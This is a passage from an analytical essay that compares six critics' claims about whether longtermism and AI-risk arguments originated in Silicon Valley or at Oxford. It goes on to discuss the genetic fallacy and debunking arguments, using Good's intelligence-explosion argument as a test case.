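Crary now says that longtermism began in Silicon Valley, but Torres wrote in 2021 essays that it took shape at Oxford. This is the clearest contradiction among the six accounts. Most of the other differences arise because the critics traced the origins of different things, such as slogans (Daub) or values (Gebru and Torres).

| Account | Place named | What the critic puts there | Main evidence | Authors, institutions and venues |
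|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cegłowski, 2016 | Silicon Valley; "American" values | Believers and investors; a temperament | How executives behave; likeness to cults | Names Bostrom and his book, no institution |
| Daub, 2020 | Silicon Valley, meaning the whole industry | Simplified old ideas, apparently not AI risk | Slogans set beside older texts | Good on authors, weak on how the ideas reached the industry |
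| Torres alone, 2021–2023 | Oxford; Silicon Valley for money | Longtermism; its donors and admirers | Longtermists' writings; donations; own experience | Good on longtermism; few workplaces for AI risk |
| Gebru and Torres, 2024 | Britain and the United States | The values behind the race to build AGI | Quotations; shared members; funding | Good on seven movements, not on AI risk |
| Becker, 2025 | Silicon Valley on the cover; Oxford and others inside | A billionaires' faith; longtermism | Interviews; science fiction; executives' statements; funding | Good on longtermism, partial on AI risk |
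| Crary, 2026 | Silicon Valley (Oxford in 2023) | The origin of longtermism | Email list; blogs; endorsements; funding | Names and dates, but few locations |

The critics are much better at saying who developed longtermism than who first argued that machines might be dangerous. Cegłowski and Crary mention neither Turing nor Good, and Good appears in one note in Torres's history with Beard. The same gap appears in a later post by Torres, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, which describes a belief in superintelligence and a future among the stars as "the worldview of Silicon Valley". Of the ten texts Torres recommends for understanding that worldview, the earliest is from 1998, 33 years after Good's paper.

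The list is also odd for a Silicon Valley worldview, because none of its ten works seems to have come from there. Max More wrote his two in Los Angeles and Texas. Yudkowsky hadn't yet moved to California when he wrote his. Bostrom's four come from Yale and Oxford. Kurzweil's book comes from Massachusetts and Goertzel's from the Washington area. The last is a 2022 overview by Elise Bohan, who worked at Bostrom's institute.

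The six accounts are not independent of each other, either. Torres wrote one, co-wrote another, advised Crary, and is one of Becker's sources on climate change. But Torres says in the post that Becker came up with his "ideology of technological salvation" before reading Torres's work with Gebru, so the two seem to have reached the same view on that point separately.

### Believers, funders and the critics who name Oxford

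Most of the evidence is about people who believed or funded the ideas, as one would expect from critics who are mainly worried about power. Crary reports that Bill Gates said he would "highly recommend" *Superintelligence*, and that the Future of Life Institute received $14 million from Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin's donation came in 2021, seven years after Bostrom's book, so it shows how rich the cause had become, not who started it. It also isn't obviously Silicon Valley money, since Buterin was born in Russia and grew up in Canada.

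The views of a few dozen famous believers are also weak evidence of what people in the region generally believe. Torres writes in the post that "Nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist". A reader on LessWrong thought this must be badly wrong, and guessed that 5 to 10 per cent of adults in Silicon Valley and under 20 per cent of tech employees are transhumanists. Neither cited a survey. Becker's impression that most workers haven't been persuaded fits the reader's guess better, though it is only an impression.

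The critics who name Oxford are more precise about authorship, but only when they discuss longtermism. Torres and Becker say which philosopher worked in which building, but neither gives a comparable account of the AI risk arguments. Crary's 2026 talk mentions Oxford repeatedly and gives more names and dates than her 2023 article, but the talk, unlike the article, wrongly places the arguments' origin in Silicon Valley. Daub, who has no reason to discuss Oxford, is the most careful of the six about distinguishing the person who wrote an idea down from the people who later used it.

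### Titles and retellings

Two of the six accounts, both books for general readers, name Silicon Valley in their titles. Becker's subtitle refers to Silicon Valley's "crusade", and Daub's to its "intellectual bedrock". Both books focus less on the region than their titles suggest. The titles of the essays, talks and papers name no place, so the books' titles may have more to do with sales than with what the critics think.

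Retellings usually put more emphasis on region than the originals do. Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres and Boing Boing's 2026 piece on Cegłowski both give Silicon Valley a bigger role than the originals did. A news-agency story about Torres's criticisms in the Taipei Times (2023) began by calling longtermism "Silicon Valley’s favorite philosophy", though it later said that the movement and its relatives were influential in universities "from Oxford to Stanford". The opening is accurate, since a favourite philosophy can come from anywhere, but a hurried reader will remember only the place. USC's reading list *Silicon Valley-isms* puts longtermism and singularitarianism under that heading, and students will probably assume from it that the ideas came from Silicon Valley.

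Jaiswal's summary of Gebru and Torres is an exception, since it keeps their wording. Another is the podcast OVERSHOOT's introduction to Crary's view, which says that effective altruism and longtermism were "both shaped by" Silicon Valley's fantasies. That is milder and easier to defend than her own claim that longtermism originated in Silicon Valley.

### Replacing the label with the record

One way to test how much a regional label matters is to replace it with the documented authors and places and see whether the critic's conclusion still follows.

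The record doesn't change Cegłowski's main conclusion. He ended by worrying about surveillance and about how people exploit one another through machine learning, and a book can distract programmers from those problems whether it comes from Oxford or Palo Alto. But his image of believers frightened by their own shadows fails, at least as an explanation of where the idea came from, because people who had never met a Silicon Valley executive had already described the danger.

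Daub's conclusion is also unchanged, because he had already located the authors correctly. Only someone who cited his subtitle as proof that arguments about AI risk began in California would need to reconsider.

Torres's case against longtermism is that it excuses terrible suffering now for the sake of people who may exist later. If that is a fair description, the view is just as bad coming from Yale or Rutgers as from Oxford, so Torres's conclusion doesn't depend on where the view came from. Origin matters more to the later post, which treats the ideas as the culture of a region. Brennan, who dislikes the acronym, agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share a worldview that is often "invisible to them", but that worldview could have come from elsewhere. Torres suggests that a deeper history would go back to the Californian ideology that Barbrook and Cameron described, and beyond it to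 capitalism and Francis Bacon's programme of mastering nature through science. But Torres adds, "I have yet to publish anything on this topic", and the claim about culture is weaker without that history.

Gebru and Torres never relied on Silicon Valley, so the label to replace in their account is "Anglo-American eugenics". Adding the AI researchers of the 1950s to a history that includes Galton and Huxley weakens the thesis about motive, because some people wanted thinking machines for reasons unrelated to eugenics. Even a complete line of descent from eugenics would not establish the motive without evidence that the original purpose survived, since an idea can serve one purpose for Huxley's generation and another for engineers sixty years later.

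Torres has since narrowed the thesis. In the post, Torres counts as TESCREALists only people who think humanity ought to create a new posthuman species, and says this excludes some effective altruists. That answers part of Brennan's complaint but doesn't affect the paper's argument that nobody can properly test AGI.

The record doesn't change Becker's conclusion. He told Hendrix that tech billionaires "have found a philosophy" that makes their interests look the same as humanity's, which could be true even if other people developed that philosophy. He also argues in his book that "eliminating billionaires" would make politics more stable, and that argument depends on what billionaires do with their money.

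Much the same is true of Farrell's most striking claim. Citing off-the-record conversations, he writes that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States kept the most advanced chips from China. If he is right, speculation by a mathematician in San Diego helped shape American trade policy.

The record weakens Crary's account the most. She has to drop her claim about where longtermism began, or at least narrow it to the claim that some of its inspiration circulated in Silicon Valley. Her moral objections are unaffected. One is that longtermists add up everyone's wellbeing, which leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: a huge population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller one living well. Another is that sums of wellbeing hide injustices that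 people can recognise only if they know the history behind them.

The change also weakens her explanation of why the rich like longtermism. In the 2026 talk she calls it a "small surprise" that technology leaders admired longtermism, since on her account it grew out of their own circles. If the main papers came from Yale and Oxford, the leaders' admiration needs another explanation. Crary had offered one that doesn't depend on where longtermism began. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she wrote that it succeeds because it is compatible with existing economic arrangements, including those that made its donors rich.

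AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they "align well" with Silicon Valley's ambitions and politics. This claim doesn't depend on where either movement began. One could test it by comparing the movements' funding with that of rival approaches and asking donors what appealed to them.

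Critics who say that the arguments express Silicon Valley's culture can't defend that claim by pointing only to the arguments' popularity, because the claim is also about their character. It holds only if the arguments came from Silicon Valley, and those of Turing, Good, Vinge and Bostrom did not.

### When an origin counts against a belief

Even if all four AI risk arguments had come from Palo Alto, it wouldn't follow that they were bad. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy, a name that the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced in the 1930s. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, discusses the argument that smoking bans are suspect because the Nazis had one. That argument fails because there is overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and doctors would have found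 it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

Crary was right to tell her Dutch audience that "money, or worldly appeal, doesn't reliably indicate good ideas", but they don't reliably indicate bad ideas either.

But the essay's title is a defence of genealogy, and there is a good defence to make. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. Someone who has always believed this discovers that a stranger once slipped them the pill. Napoleon did lose, but they would now believe it whether he had lost or not, so they should stop relying on the belief until they have looked it up. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In a 2011 paper, Guy Kahane gave the general form, which has two premises:

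- **The cause.** Some process explains why a person holds the belief.
- **The defect.** That process doesn't track the truth, so it would tend to produce the belief even if the belief were false.

If both are true and the person has no other grounds, the belief is unjustified, though it could still be correct. If a group of executives would be equally likely to believe in superintelligence whether or not it was coming, their belief is no evidence either way.

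Being in a particular place can sometimes cause people to hold a belief. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between statements true by their meaning and statements true because of how the world is, while those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. He had chosen Oxford over Harvard, and suspected that he would have rejected the distinction if he had gone to Harvard. This was a good reason to re-examine the arguments, but he couldn't determine from it which view was wrong.

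*Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) traces the worry back to early Greek critics of religion. One of them, Xenophanes, said that the Thracians' gods had blue eyes and red hair like the Thracians, and that cattle, if they could draw, would draw gods that looked like cattle. His argument works because the gods differ as their worshippers do, and it would be much weaker if everybody had described the same god.

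Cegłowski's image of shadows on the tent is a version of this argument, but the history of AI risk doesn't fit it well. Butler on his sheep farm in New Zealand, Turing in Manchester and Lem in Poland all imagined machines that outgrow human control. They weren't wholly independent, since Turing had read Butler, and Lem knew the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on control and communication in machines. But the machines they imagined don't change with the setting the way Xenophanes' gods do.

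Srinivasan doubts that genealogy is best defended as a way to undermine the justification for beliefs. One difficulty is that nearly every belief has an accidental history, including the belief that accidental histories are a problem. She is more interested in what our ideas do in the world and what might happen if people changed them. The strongest parts of the six accounts largely share this focus. Daub asks what "disruption" does for Uber, and Crary asks what longtermism does for AI companies. Those questions can be answered even if the accounts are wrong about where every author was based.

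*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It argues that Torres and Gebru's complaints about apocalyptic thinking echo a particular body of theological and political writing from the early and middle twentieth century. The resemblance may well be real, but Torres and Gebru could still be right about the people they criticise. To show that they are wrong, the post would need evidence from what those people have said and done.

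### The intelligence explosion as a test case

Good's argument is a fair test of the debunking method because he stated it so briefly. Many people in Silicon Valley now have a motive to accept it. An investor in an AI company could become very rich if machines can improve themselves, so he might well believe in an intelligence explosion whether or not one is possible. The investor's belief is therefore poor evidence that one is possible. This reasoning assumes that the motive explains why he accepts the argument, but it doesn't depend on where the argument began.

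The motive doesn't explain the argument, and nobody needs to trust Good or the investor to accept that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines. The doubtful step is still whether its successors would improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers can study that by measuring how much an improvement in AI speeds up their work and how much more effort the next improvement takes. Because it can be studied this way, the argument is more like the case against smoking than like Joyce's pill.

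Critics object at this level too. Cegłowski argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation, not to single minds, and that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips. His argument is a good reason to expect delays wherever progress depends on factories, but it applies less to a machine that rewrites software, or one whose owners already have the factories.

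Crary objects that self-improvement would require agency, meaning the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She sees no reason to expect language models to have this ability. But Good's argument is about the ability to design. Engineers could tell a machine without agency to design its successor, and then tell the successor to do the same. Her objection has more force against the idea that a machine would decide on its own to improve itself.

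The origin of an argument matters when there are no measurements and people have to rely on judgement. An investor's confidence that the improvements will continue deserves scepticism. Good's "unquestionably" deserves less, but still some, because he wanted somebody to build the machine and spent part of the same paper considering how to pay for it.
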